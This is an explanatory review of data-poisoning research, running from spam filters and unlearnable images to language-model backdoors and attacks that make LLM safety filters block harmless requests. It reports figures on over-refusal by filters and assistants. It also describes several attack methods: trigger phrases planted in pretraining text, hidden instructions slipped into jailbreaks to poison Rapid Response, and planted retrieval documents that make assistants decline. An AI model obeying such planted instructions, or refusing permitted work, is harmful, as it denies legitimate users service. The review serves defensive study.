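| 80% | 93.9% | 93.7% |

With only a tenth of the images clean, accuracy is back up to 85%, about nine points below that of a network trained entirely on clean images. The altered images contribute very little, but they don't ruin what the network learns from the clean ones. Lu and colleagues reported the same result in 2022 with an earlier method. Accuracy was still 86.9% with 80% of the images altered, and it fell to 19.9% only when they altered the remaining fifth as well.

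A spammer cannot alter all the training data because they don't write the victim's legitimate mail. At most, an attacker might supply nearly all the examples of one class, such as a new family of malware. Yu and colleagues tested something similar by adding their patterns to a single class of photographs. The network then recognised 2.7% of clean images from that class and 94.7% of clean images from the other classes. A malware filter poisoned in the same way would probably let through malware without the pattern, but users would have no reason to complain about blocked files.

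### How data owners took over the method

Someone who owns a database can alter all the data without breaking in. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could add such changes to photographs before publishing them, so that outsiders who copy the pictures cannot train useful models on them. The "attacker" is then somebody protecting their data, and the "victim" is a company training on it without permission.

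The meaning of "availability attack" changed as the method was put to new uses. Barreno and colleagues used the term for attacks that make a filter unavailable to its legitimate users. Yu and colleagues use it for attacks that make data unavailable to a model, and mention only in a footnote that some availability attacks add new examples instead. A reader who searches for the term today will find many papers about protecting photographs and few about filters.

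The protection can work for individual people without affecting everybody else. Yu and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 people in a collection of faces from 10,575 people. The trained model correctly identified those 50 in 13.6% of new photographs, compared with more than 80% for the others. The protection depends on the company training the model having no unaltered photographs of those people, which is unlikely for anyone who has been online for years.

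A company can also counter these attacks with adversarial training, which keeps altering the training images in whichever way makes them hardest for the current network to classify. This teaches the network to ignore small changes. It raised accuracy on Fowl and colleagues' poisoned CIFAR-10 images from about 7% to 83%. But adversarial training takes a lot of computation and makes models less accurate on clean data. It lowers one network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 48%.

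Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) raised a more lasting objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. People cannot change their photographs after somebody has copied them, so the company can wait for a training method that defeats the protection.

### When many parties train one model

Federated learning gives outsiders a more direct way to attack a model. A central server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. The raw data never leave the devices, so the server cannot inspect the data for poison. An attacker who controls a device can also send back a harmful change without finding data that would produce it.

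A plain average gives no protection because the mean has a very low breakdown point. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that a single dishonest participant can make the average take any value.

The simplest remedy is to cap the size of each device's change. One device in 100 can then move the average by at most a hundredth of the cap. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) tested untargeted attacks against simple defences like this. They argued that earlier studies had given attackers an unrealistic share of the devices, often 20% or more. In a service with millions of users, that would mean taking over hundreds of thousands of phones. They found that with realistic shares, well below 1%, the simple defences kept the damage small, even against new attacks they had designed.

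Sampling helps too. If the server picks 50 devices at random for each round and an attacker controls one in 1,000, about 95% of rounds will include no dishonest device, and honest devices can undo some of the damage from the other 5%. This is less reassuring for a model trained by ten hospitals, where one dishonest hospital is 10% of the participants.

### Planting a trigger in a language model

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from public web pages that anyone can write. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker may need to control very little of that text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then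 a rare marker phrase, then random words.

With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the marker phrase. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much text and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data.

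This is a backdoor, although the study calls it a denial-of-service attack. The models still worked normally for anyone who didn't use the phrase, so the attack didn't make them worse in general.

The difference probably comes from how much clean data counteracts the poison. The marker phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so the 250 documents are almost the only evidence about what should follow it, and adding more clean text doesn't change that. Rare words are the weak point of SpamBayes for the same reason. An attacker who wanted a model to write gibberish in reply to everyday questions would have to outweigh all the good text that resembles those questions.

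The poisoned documents in the study averaged about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and the largest model trained on some 260 billion tokens. At that length, it would take about 1.5 million poisoned documents to make up 1% of the training text. Even that might not do noticeable harm, because image networks tolerated bad examples well when nobody had optimised them.

An attacker could get closer to an availability attack by choosing a trigger that people use, such as the name of a product. Anyone who asked about the product would get nonsense. But the training data would also contain clean text about the product, so 250 documents might no longer be enough.

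### Feeding bad text to AI crawlers

Some people now try to poison language models as a protest. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* (The Register, January 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to link to corrupted material, including computer code with subtle mistakes, so that the programs AI companies use to collect web pages for training (crawlers) will pick it up.

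According to The Register, the October 2025 study helped inspire the project. But that study showed that a few documents can teach a model a particular response to a rare phrase. Code with scattered mistakes has no such phrase, so it would have to make models worse at programming in general, despite the large amount of correct code in their training data. AI companies also filter and deduplicate the text they collect, which could remove much of the faulty code before training.

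Nobody seems to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. A useful test would train two small models on the same text, one with the project's pages added in a realistic proportion, and compare how well they write code.

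## Can the safety filters around language models be made unusable?

Many companies that offer a language model run a second, smaller model to screen requests and often answers. If this filter flags a request as unsafe, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. A false positive therefore denies service to someone who made a harmless request, much as a spam filter does when it hides a real email.

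Even a low error rate affects many people on a large service. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.5% blocks 5,000 of them, and a rate of 50% blocks 500,000. Researchers have pushed the false-positive rates of several filters past 50% in laboratory tests, but usually only for traffic that the attacker could reach.

Some false positives are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets the filters on its Claude models to block some requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this a safety margin.

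### Text slipped into someone's request

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies attackers who want a filter to block a particular user. In the main scenario, the victim's app adds a fixed template to every request. The attacker secretly adds text to the template, perhaps by exploiting a bug in the app or by tricking the victim into downloading an altered template. The added text is only about 30 characters long and may look meaningless, but it makes the filter block almost everything the victim sends.

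A search program finds this text by starting with an openly harmful request and repeatedly swapping or removing words. It keeps versions that still make the filter block a varied set of harmless requests, and favours short ones that no longer resemble the original.

The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, a free filter from Meta, as well as three language models that do their own refusing. The harmless requests included everyday questions, programming tasks and maths problems. The table shows the share that each model blocked:

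| Model | Attacker has the model, text at the end | Attacker has the model, text at a random place | Attacker can only send queries, text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 54% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97% | 80% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | 94% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 53% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 16% |

The newest Llama Guard was the easiest of the three to attack. GPT-4o was much harder to attack, and text designed for Llama Guard 3 made it refuse only 0.7% of requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's stronger reasoning helped, but they did not test this. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial services.

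They also tried two kinds of defence designed to stop harmful requests from getting through. One makes random changes to each request, and the other adds protective text. Both reduced the attack's success, though apparently not below 40%. Even without an attack, some versions caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, which would be over 100,000 a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily.

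The attack affects only requests that use a template the attacker can change. Suppose someone tampers with the templates in the apps of 1,000 customers who each send 20 requests a day. The service becomes useless to those customers, but they send only 2% of its million daily requests. Restoring the templates ends the attack, because the filter never changed.

### Doctored images and slow filters

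An attacker can publish altered pictures and wait for people to use them, without breaking into anyone's app. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made small changes to ordinary photographs so that filters for images and text would judge them unsafe. The attacker doesn't know what a user will write alongside the picture, so the method makes the filter's internal representation of the picture resemble those of many different unsafe images.

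The attack made four free filters block between 76% and 86% of realistic requests containing the altered pictures, without changing any pixel value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The filters had blocked almost none of the same requests with the original photographs. Blurring or compressing the pictures helped only a little. In a test with smaller changes, the best of these simple defences cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 61%.

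However, pictures made for one filter worked on another less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that this suits a company attacking a competitor, since its own filter would be unaffected. It also means the attacker needs a copy of the victim's filter, which is easy to get only if the filter is public.

The pictures would also have to become very popular. If one in every 1,000 harmless requests contained such a picture, and the filter blocked 80% of those, a service with a million requests a day would lose 800. That is fewer than the 5,000 it would lose to an ordinary false-positive rate of 0.5%.

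Attackers can also make a filter too slow to use. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack on filters that reason about each action an AI agent proposes. The attacker plants text in material the agent reads, which makes the filter reason for much longer while the agent waits. The attack needs no false positives, but it fits NIST's broad definition of an availability breakdown.

### Poisoning the filter's own training data

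An attacker who poisons a filter could affect everyone who uses it without touching their requests. Safety training can already produce false positives by accident. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn to associate refusal with harmless cues in dangerous requests, much as SpamBayes learned to associate spam with ordinary words.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed how an attacker could cause this on purpose. They attacked Rapid Response, a method for updating a filter quickly when people find new ways around it:

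1. The owner collects a jailbreak, meaning a request worded to get past the safety measures.
2. A language model writes several variations of it.
3. The owner labels the variations unsafe and trains the filter on them.

The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the model in the second step. The instructions make that model write harmless requests of the attacker's choosing instead of variations on the jailbreak, and the filter learns that these requests are unsafe. Autograph had a similar weakness, because it labelled harmless web requests as suspicious based on who had sent them.

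The researchers tested this on Llama Guard 4 with 6,000 training examples, half of them harmless. To poison 1% of the examples, the attacker needed only 18 of the 900 jailbreaks the owner had collected. Depending on the attacker's target, the retrained filter blocked every multiple-choice question, 98% of questions about professional law, or at least 95% of requests that mentioned ChatGPT. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none of the multiple-choice or law questions.

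Results for general requests are less clear. The paper's introduction gives a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but its detailed results report 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Even at the lower rates, a filter that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 390,000 to 500,000 of them. The same filter blocked 0.8% to 3.2% of harmless requests when retrained without poison.

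An owner who tested the new filter on ordinary requests before releasing it would notice an error rate of 39%. Huang and colleagues accept that such a filter is undeployable, and they expect narrower attacks to be harder to detect. If 10,000 of a million harmless requests concern law, blocking 98% of them stops 9,800 requests but raises the overall false-positive rate by only about one percentage point. But the attacks on particular subjects also blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects, which could make the attacks easier to detect.

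One defence uses a language model to inspect each jailbreak before the second step. It missed about 10% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. A better defence used a model trained to ignore hidden instructions to write the variations, which reduced the false-positive rate on law questions from 98% to 0%. But the attack used fixed, handwritten instructions, and Huang and colleagues expect a more adaptable attacker to do better.

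According to the paper, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in some of its safeguards. The experiments used the researchers' own copy of the process, so they don't show whether a poisoned jailbreak would pass the checks at a real company.

An insider may have an easier way to make an assistant unusable. After Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ten examples of refusals to ordinary questions, it refused 57% of harmless requests. GPT-4o refused only 2% after the same training. This attack requires access to the assistant's training, and it changes the assistant rather than a separate filter.

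### Planted documents that make an assistant decline

Some assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. The search picks the few documents closest in meaning to the question, and the language model reads them along with the question. If the collection includes reviews or web pages, an outsider may be able to add a document that makes the assistant refuse to answer.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested this with one planted document per question. Their attacker could send questions to the assistant and keep editing the document until the assistant no longer gave the answer. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

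On six free language models, the planted documents blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the assistant had previously answered, depending on the model and the setup. The search never returned a planted document for the other test questions. Documents made for the six free models blocked at most 13% of questions on eight larger or commercial models.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) used the assistant's safety training more directly in *Hoist with His Own Petard*. They planted documents that contain a dangerous question and steer the assistant towards it, so the assistant refuses even though the user asked something harmless. With one document per question, GPT-4 declined 79% of the target questions on one collection and about 25% on two others. If the attacker knows how the search works, one document can block several similar questions.

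These collections held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, but their size gave little protection because the assistant reads only the few that the search returns. When Shafran and colleagues had the assistant read ten texts instead of five, the attack's success rate fell from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another. Rewording the user's question reduced the rate to 16% or less. Many of their planted documents were gibberish that a program could easily detect.

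In one comparison, the model that a benchmark rated most trustworthy was also the easiest to block. A cautious model may well be easier to push into refusing, but the comparison covered only three models.

An attacker who plants a document exploits the assistant's own tendency to decline. The attack does not retrain a filter, and it works even if the assistant has none. The damage is limited to questions for which the search finds the document. The nearest spam equivalent is the focused attack on a single email, except that the owner can undo this attack by deleting the document.

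### How far does the comparison with spam hold?

In the SpamBayes experiments, the filter learned from all incoming mail. Companies have more control over what their safety filters learn. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice, creating new training data from those rules, and testing the retrained filter. Outsiders have much less opportunity to influence that process than they would in a system that learns from jailbreaks collected in real use.

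Outsiders can still influence retraining without poisoning the training data. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. An attacker who wanted more false positives might be able to cause them by finding new ways past the filter.

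Wrongly blocked requests are easier to notice than missing email. Priya may never learn that her spam filter hid a message, but someone whose request is refused knows immediately. Fable 5 also notifies users when it passes a request to a weaker model. The company can count how often its filter triggers, but it still has to work out which of those requests were harmless. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which includes the times they triggered correctly.

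Passing a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, but how much less depends on the task. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

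The biggest difference from spam is who can switch the filter off. Priya can switch off her filter, and so can a developer who has added Llama Guard to an app, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes being blocked while fixing a security flaw in his own product. To get an exemption, he would have had to show identification and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. He complains that criminals can just use models without safeguards.

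A company that runs a language model can switch its safety filter off, but it may accept many false positives first. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because it considered the possible harm from misuse too great. It kept the filter and in August released a version that reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%. An attacker therefore can't count on a company like this to turn off its filter, as a spammer might hope an annoyed user would.

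However, Anthropic knew why its filter was blocking biology questions. A company whose filter suddenly blocked half of all harmless requests for no obvious reason would probably go back to the previous version. That would restore service quickly, but the older filter would not have been trained to recognise the newest jailbreaks.

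## Why did robustness research after 2013 turn to other attacks?

After about 2012, few researchers tried to poison a working filter so that it would block harmless input. Research on attacks against machine learning grew enormously, but most of it concerned test-time attacks, often on image classifiers, and later backdoors. Researchers have given some of the reasons for this shift, and others are inferred from what they published and when.

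### What the counts show

By 2013, test-time attacks and poisoning had developed side by side for almost a decade, so the change did not come from suddenly discovering test-time attacks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) trace research on attacking machine learning to 2004, rather than to the 2014 work on image networks where it is commonly believed to have begun. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few words could get spam past a simple filter.

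Research on poisoning grew after 2013. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, searched Google Scholar for papers that mention poisoning attacks on machine learning in the title or abstract. The search found none for 2013, one for 2014, two for 2017 and 22 for 2021. It missed at least one paper, since it found none for 2015, when Xiao and colleagues published a paper with "training data poisoning" in its title. But *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reviews more than 80 papers, describes a similar pattern, in which work on poisoning appeared in the mid-2000s and became common only in the late 2010s.

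The best comparison between types of attack comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading computer security conferences. Adding up the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Main attack studied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attack | 13 | 13 | 20 | 46 |
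| Poisoning | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Finding out whose data trained a model | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Copying a model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Just over half of the papers study test-time attacks. The number of papers on poisoning rose sharply in 2021, and Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that researchers were responding to the 2020 interviews in which companies named poisoning as their main worry.

These figures don't separate poisoning for availability from poisoning for integrity, but at least nine of the 18 poisoning papers concern backdoors. Twelve of the 88 papers used data on malware, phishing or network traffic, and only one of those twelve, a study of backdoors in malware detectors, was about poisoning. The survey somewhat understates interest in attacks that cause general damage to models, because it leaves out federated learning, where researchers continued to study them.

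Nobody seems to have counted availability attacks on filters, and searching for the label would not work because papers use it inconsistently. Qiu classifies the attack by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines as an integrity attack, although it aimed to raise the model's overall error. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) classifies the same attack under availability. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses "availability" for attacks that exhaust a system's resources.

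Biggio and Roli's history suggests that studies of attacks on particular security tools became rare. The poisoning attacks they list from 2006 to 2010 mostly targeted such tools, including a generator of malware signatures, a spam filter and a network monitor. Later attacks targeted general learning methods, and researchers usually tested them on standard datasets. Researchers still used spam data, but to benchmark classifiers rather than to study a filter and its users.

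Researchers kept studying general damage in other settings. Of the roughly 45 poisoning attacks on image classifiers that Cinà and colleagues catalogue, about a third are indiscriminate. Some add a few heavily altered examples, and others alter every example slightly, as in the work on unlearnable data. But almost no studies still combined a real filter, a small amount of poison from an outsider, and a measure of how much legitimate input the user loses, as the SpamBayes study had.

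### A problem that was easy to measure

In 2013, two groups independently found that small, calculated changes to an input could fool a neural network. Biggio and Roli explain that the groups had different motives.

Biggio's group wanted to test security filters. Šrndić and Laskov had recently built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive disguise got only 0.025% of the files past it. They suspected the detector was robust because it combined a file's features in a complicated, nonlinear way. But Biggio's group used the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the detector's score fastest, to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

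The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, wanted to understand what image networks learn. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible. According to Biggio and Roli, this surprising result attracted enormous interest from researchers in both computer vision and security. By 2018, they counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years.

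The problem plausibly spread because it was easy to measure, though this is an inference that Biggio and Roli do not make. A researcher can take a trained network and a public set of images, limit how much each pixel may change, and report how many images the network gets wrong. Another group can then try to beat that number under the same limit. A study like the one on SpamBayes requires many more choices, such as who supplies the mail, how often the filter retrains and whether a message marked "unsure" counts as lost. The researcher also has to retrain the filter for every amount of poison.

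The survey by Apruzzese and colleagues fits this explanation. Of the 88 papers it covers, 63% used images, about 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, and about 80% tested a single model instead of a system with several parts.

But ease of measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect of poisoning on an image classifier is easy to measure too. Later studies did this by comparing accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after poisoning. Deep learning was also becoming popular for reasons unrelated to security, and would probably have drawn researchers towards images even without the 2013 discovery.

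Biggio and Roli criticise the habit of looking for the smallest change that fools a model. That change is easy to measure and shows how sensitive the model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. They recommend measuring how performance falls as the attack gets stronger, as Nelson and colleagues had done for SpamBayes by varying the share of attack emails.

### Would anyone release a damaged model?

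Cinà and colleagues give a more direct reason for avoiding general damage. Suppose a company cannot afford to train its own model, so it sends its data to an outside firm and gets a trained model back. Before using the model, the company tests it on data the firm has never seen, and will reject it if the firm has ruined its accuracy. A dishonest firm therefore needs an attack that leaves ordinary accuracy high, such as a backdoor.

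The argument is sound for this case, but it applies only to outsourced training. Cinà and colleagues place indiscriminate attacks in two other settings, where the victim collects data from outsiders and does the training. Their shorter article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), restates the argument with the same limit and opens with an example of a focused attack on a spam filter. Cinà and colleagues evidently don't think validation has made such attacks impossible.

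Whether validation would protect a regularly retrained filter depends on how the owner retrains it. SpamBayes ran on a user's own computer, and nobody checked each new version before it went into use, so users discovered a faulty version by losing mail. An organisation that retrains weekly could do better by testing each new version on trusted messages before switching to it. A full dictionary attack that blocks 36% of legitimate mail would be obvious in such a test, even with only 100 legitimate messages.

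A patient attacker might evade the check if the owner compares each version of the filter only with the previous one. Suppose the owner rejects any update that raises the false positive rate by more than one percentage point. An attacker who adds 0.9 points a week will pass every test, and after ten weeks the filter will block an extra 9% of legitimate mail. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. But the trusted messages used for testing must also be recent, because legitimate email changes, and the attacker may have influenced the newer messages.

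Validation is also weak against focused attacks, for the same reason RONI is. A network monitor's owner who has no labelled examples of attacks can check only the number of alarms, which chaff reduces.

Rejecting a damaged update does not completely defeat the attacker either. If every new version fails its test, the owner has to keep using the old one, which gradually becomes worse at recognising new spam. An attacker who can poison each week's data could therefore keep the filter out of date even if the owner never uses a damaged version. The owner can avoid this only by finding and removing the poison.

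Retraining can also hinder test-time attacks, because an input crafted to fool this week's model may fail against next week's. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that deployed models keep changing. For a poisoner, however, retraining is an opportunity to attack.

### Poisoning became harder to study on neural networks

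As researchers moved to larger neural networks, the old methods of finding harmful training examples became too slow. The time for an essential step grows with the cube of the number of weights, so that step takes eight times as long for a network with twice as many weights. In 2018, Biggio and Roli described the standard method as impractical for deep networks and attempts to poison these networks as preliminary. Cinà and colleagues also attribute the limited progress to this slowness.

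Most of the attacks that researchers could run also had little effect on a neural network's accuracy. In 2018, a student choosing a research topic could fool a network at test time by altering almost any image, or use weeks of computing time to lower its accuracy by one percentage point.

Weak results can explain only part of this shift, because researchers published the clearest evidence of them in 2022, long after interest had moved elsewhere. Failed experiments may have discouraged people earlier, but such failures are rarely reported. Attacks on networks may also have stayed weak for years because few people worked on them.

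A result on neural networks also may not hold for filters that use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 89% of the papers in their survey tested only neural networks, although companies still use other kinds of learning. Facebook's system for detecting spam and other abuse, for example, combines neural networks with simpler models and handwritten rules.

### What an attacker gains

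Most criminals gain more from a specific mistake by a filter than from its general failure. A phishing gang wants its page to get past the detector, and gains nothing when the detector blocks a bank's real website. Apruzzese and colleagues say that a real attacker may poison a dataset to get something past a filter, but does not want to poison it for its own sake.

The known attempts to poison Gmail's filter fit this view, but the attempts to make antivirus products block harmless files do not.

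Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against assuming that an attacker's gain equals the victim's loss. In their example, ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, but the company that sold the detector may lose almost nothing. The difference can be just as large in an availability attack. An attacker might win a contract by blocking one bid, without causing the filter's owner any visible loss.

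An attacker who wants to disrupt a business often has simpler options than poisoning its filter, such as flooding its website with traffic. Poisoning requires the attacker to wait for the filter to retrain and hope that nobody notices, so the attacker will probably choose the flood. Poisoning makes more sense when the attacker wants the disruption to look like an accident, or wants only certain messages to disappear.

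Attackers' motives poorly explain what researchers chose to study, because criminals don't use the test-time attacks that replaced poisoning in the literature either. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then looked at a commercial phishing detector that had been unsure about 9,174 web pages in one month. They went through 4,600 of these pages and found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it, using simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo. Nothing they saw required calculating a gradient, though they could not prove that nobody had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient-based attacks as impractical against real intrusion detectors, since outsiders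 cannot see the model's workings or send it test queries.

If researchers had chosen attacks to study based on what criminals did, they would have spent more time on blurred logos. But the search for phishing pages doesn't show how common availability attacks are, because it covered only pages that one detector classified with low confidence. A poisoned detector might block a harmless page with complete confidence, so the search could have missed such attacks.

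### From personal programs to central services

In 2008, people could download SpamBayes and train it on their own mail. Today, large companies filter most email and social media posts on their own servers. This shift may have made poisoning less practical and harder to study, but that explanation for the change in research is an inference and does not appear in any of the surveys.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe the system at Facebook, where one of them worked. It has four layers:

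1. The first tries to block bots and automated scripts.
2. The next checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. Another looks for suspicious behaviour, such as posting unusually fast.
4. The last examines the content of the post.

Only the last layer resembles the filters in most research papers. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The description concerns spammers who want to get through, but the same checks would hinder someone trying to plant large amounts of training data.

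A central service learns from so many people that an attacker must send far more email to make up the same share of its training data than it would for one person's filter. Supplying 1% of the training mail takes about 100 emails for an inbox of 10,000 messages and about 10 million for a service that trains on a billion.

A narrow attack may need far fewer messages. Suppose half of the billion messages are ham, and a small company's name appears in 1,000 of them and in no spam. If the service scored words as SpamBayes does, 9,000 spam messages containing the name, only 0.0009% of the training mail, would raise its score to 0.9. The same messages could include the names of the company's products and staff. A modern service uses more evidence than word scores, but the example shows that a larger training set does not automatically protect words that are rare in it. If the attack worked, it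 would also affect every user of the service.

Centralisation had a clearer effect on what researchers could test. Anyone could study SpamBayes on their own computer, but a university researcher cannot retrain Gmail's filter with poisoned mail. About four in five papers surveyed by Apruzzese and colleagues used only models the researchers had built themselves. None of the surveyed papers tested a real system that runs out of its users' sight, as a company's spam or intrusion detector often does. Apruzzese and colleagues think this is because such systems are confidential and permission is hard to get.

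### How backdoors took over poisoning research

From 2017, backdoor attacks gave researchers interested in poisoning a more attractive problem. In the best-known early example, Gu and colleagues added a small yellow sticker to pictures of stop signs and labelled the altered pictures as speed limit signs. The trained model recognised ordinary stop signs but misclassified any with a sticker. The attacker needed almost no knowledge of the model and did not have to search for the worst possible training example.

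Backdoors also avoided the problems that had made availability attacks hard to study. They worked well on neural networks and left ordinary accuracy high enough to pass validation. Researchers could easily report success as the share of marked images that the model misclassified. Shared resources for studying backdoors followed, including a large collection of clean and poisoned models from a NIST competition, which Cinà and colleagues mention.

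The imbalance is clearest in defences. Cinà and colleagues found about fifty tested against backdoors with a visible patch, but fewer than twenty for indiscriminate poisoning, including RONI. None of the defences for indiscriminate poisoning had been tested against optimised attacks that leave the labels correct. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, found very few before 2020, a marked increase from 2021 and continued interest in 2025.

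Backdoors appeared in 2017, too late to explain why attention moved in 2013, but they help to explain why the revival of poisoning research brought so little new work on filters that block too much. In 2018, Biggio and Roli still listed availability poisoning among the most common attacks and described backdoors as a recent addition.

Attention has since moved again. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that learn from tables of data, a common format for payment and network connection records. The number of papers on these attacks rose until 2021 and then levelled off. The review suggests that generative AI may have drawn researchers away. Some of them brought back the question of false positives by attacking the safety filters around language models.

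### Was the neglect reasonable?

A company with a limited security budget had good reasons to give availability attacks low priority. A full dictionary attack is easy to notice and fairly easy to stop or undo, and developers who watched real spam did not report seeing it used regularly.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with what the attacker would gain. The likelihood and the possible damage together give the risk, and a defence is worth having if the risk justifies its cost. Poisoning an entire email service to block everybody's mail is unlikely by this standard, since it would be expensive and few people would profit.

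*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to widely publicised attacks. It argues that some would not achieve anything a real attacker wants. For others, it argues, academics showed that the attack was possible, but it was unclear who else would want to carry it out. Both objections apply to the broad dictionary attack, especially now that operators of a large filter can repair it centrally.

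These reasons apply less well to the focused attack, in which a rival tries to get one company's messages blocked. That attack can require few resources, its benefit is easy to see, and neither RONI nor a routine accuracy test is likely to catch it. Researchers had largely answered their question about the broad attack by 2010, but dropping the focused attack was harder to justify because two sets of results disagreed and there was no reliable defence against it.

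Practitioners did not share the researchers' priorities either. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports how 139 of them rated several threats. Poisoning had the highest average rating, 2.37, compared with 1.99 for test-time attacks and 1.76 for backdoors. The difference between poisoning and test-time attacks is of borderline statistical significance, and the question didn't distinguish poisoning that causes false positives from other kinds. Still, these ratings are hard to reconcile with a literature in which test-time attacks outnumbered poisoning by more than two to one.

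There is also a general argument against waiting for criminals to act: an owner who only reacts will be unprepared for anything new. Rapid Response, for example, repeated a weakness that research on spam filters and worm signatures had exposed years earlier. Biggio and Roli advise designers to imagine likely attacks, simulate them and prepare a defence if the damage would be serious.

Methods for crafting test-time attacks later helped researchers find text and images that make safety filters refuse harmless requests. But defences from this earlier research usually aim to stop harmful input from getting through, and a defence can do that while the filter still blocks far too much. Improvements in robustness, as researchers normally measured it, therefore did not necessarily protect the filter's users.

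Several researchers now want studies of attacks to resemble real conditions more closely. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) calls for this in its title. Cinà and colleagues want poisoning studies to assume that the attacker controls only a small part of the data and knows little about the system, and to test attacks on real, defended applications. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to consider the whole system, including the parts that collect training data, and to estimate the human effort an attack requires.

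The SpamBayes study met some of these requirements in 2008, although its attack emails were implausibly long. Following the new advice would therefore return some research to questions the field had largely dropped. But the advice could exclude those questions again if "realistic" came to mean only attacks known to have been used. Attacks on filters can go unrecorded because an owner whose poisoned filter blocks a legitimate message may just think the filter is badly tuned.
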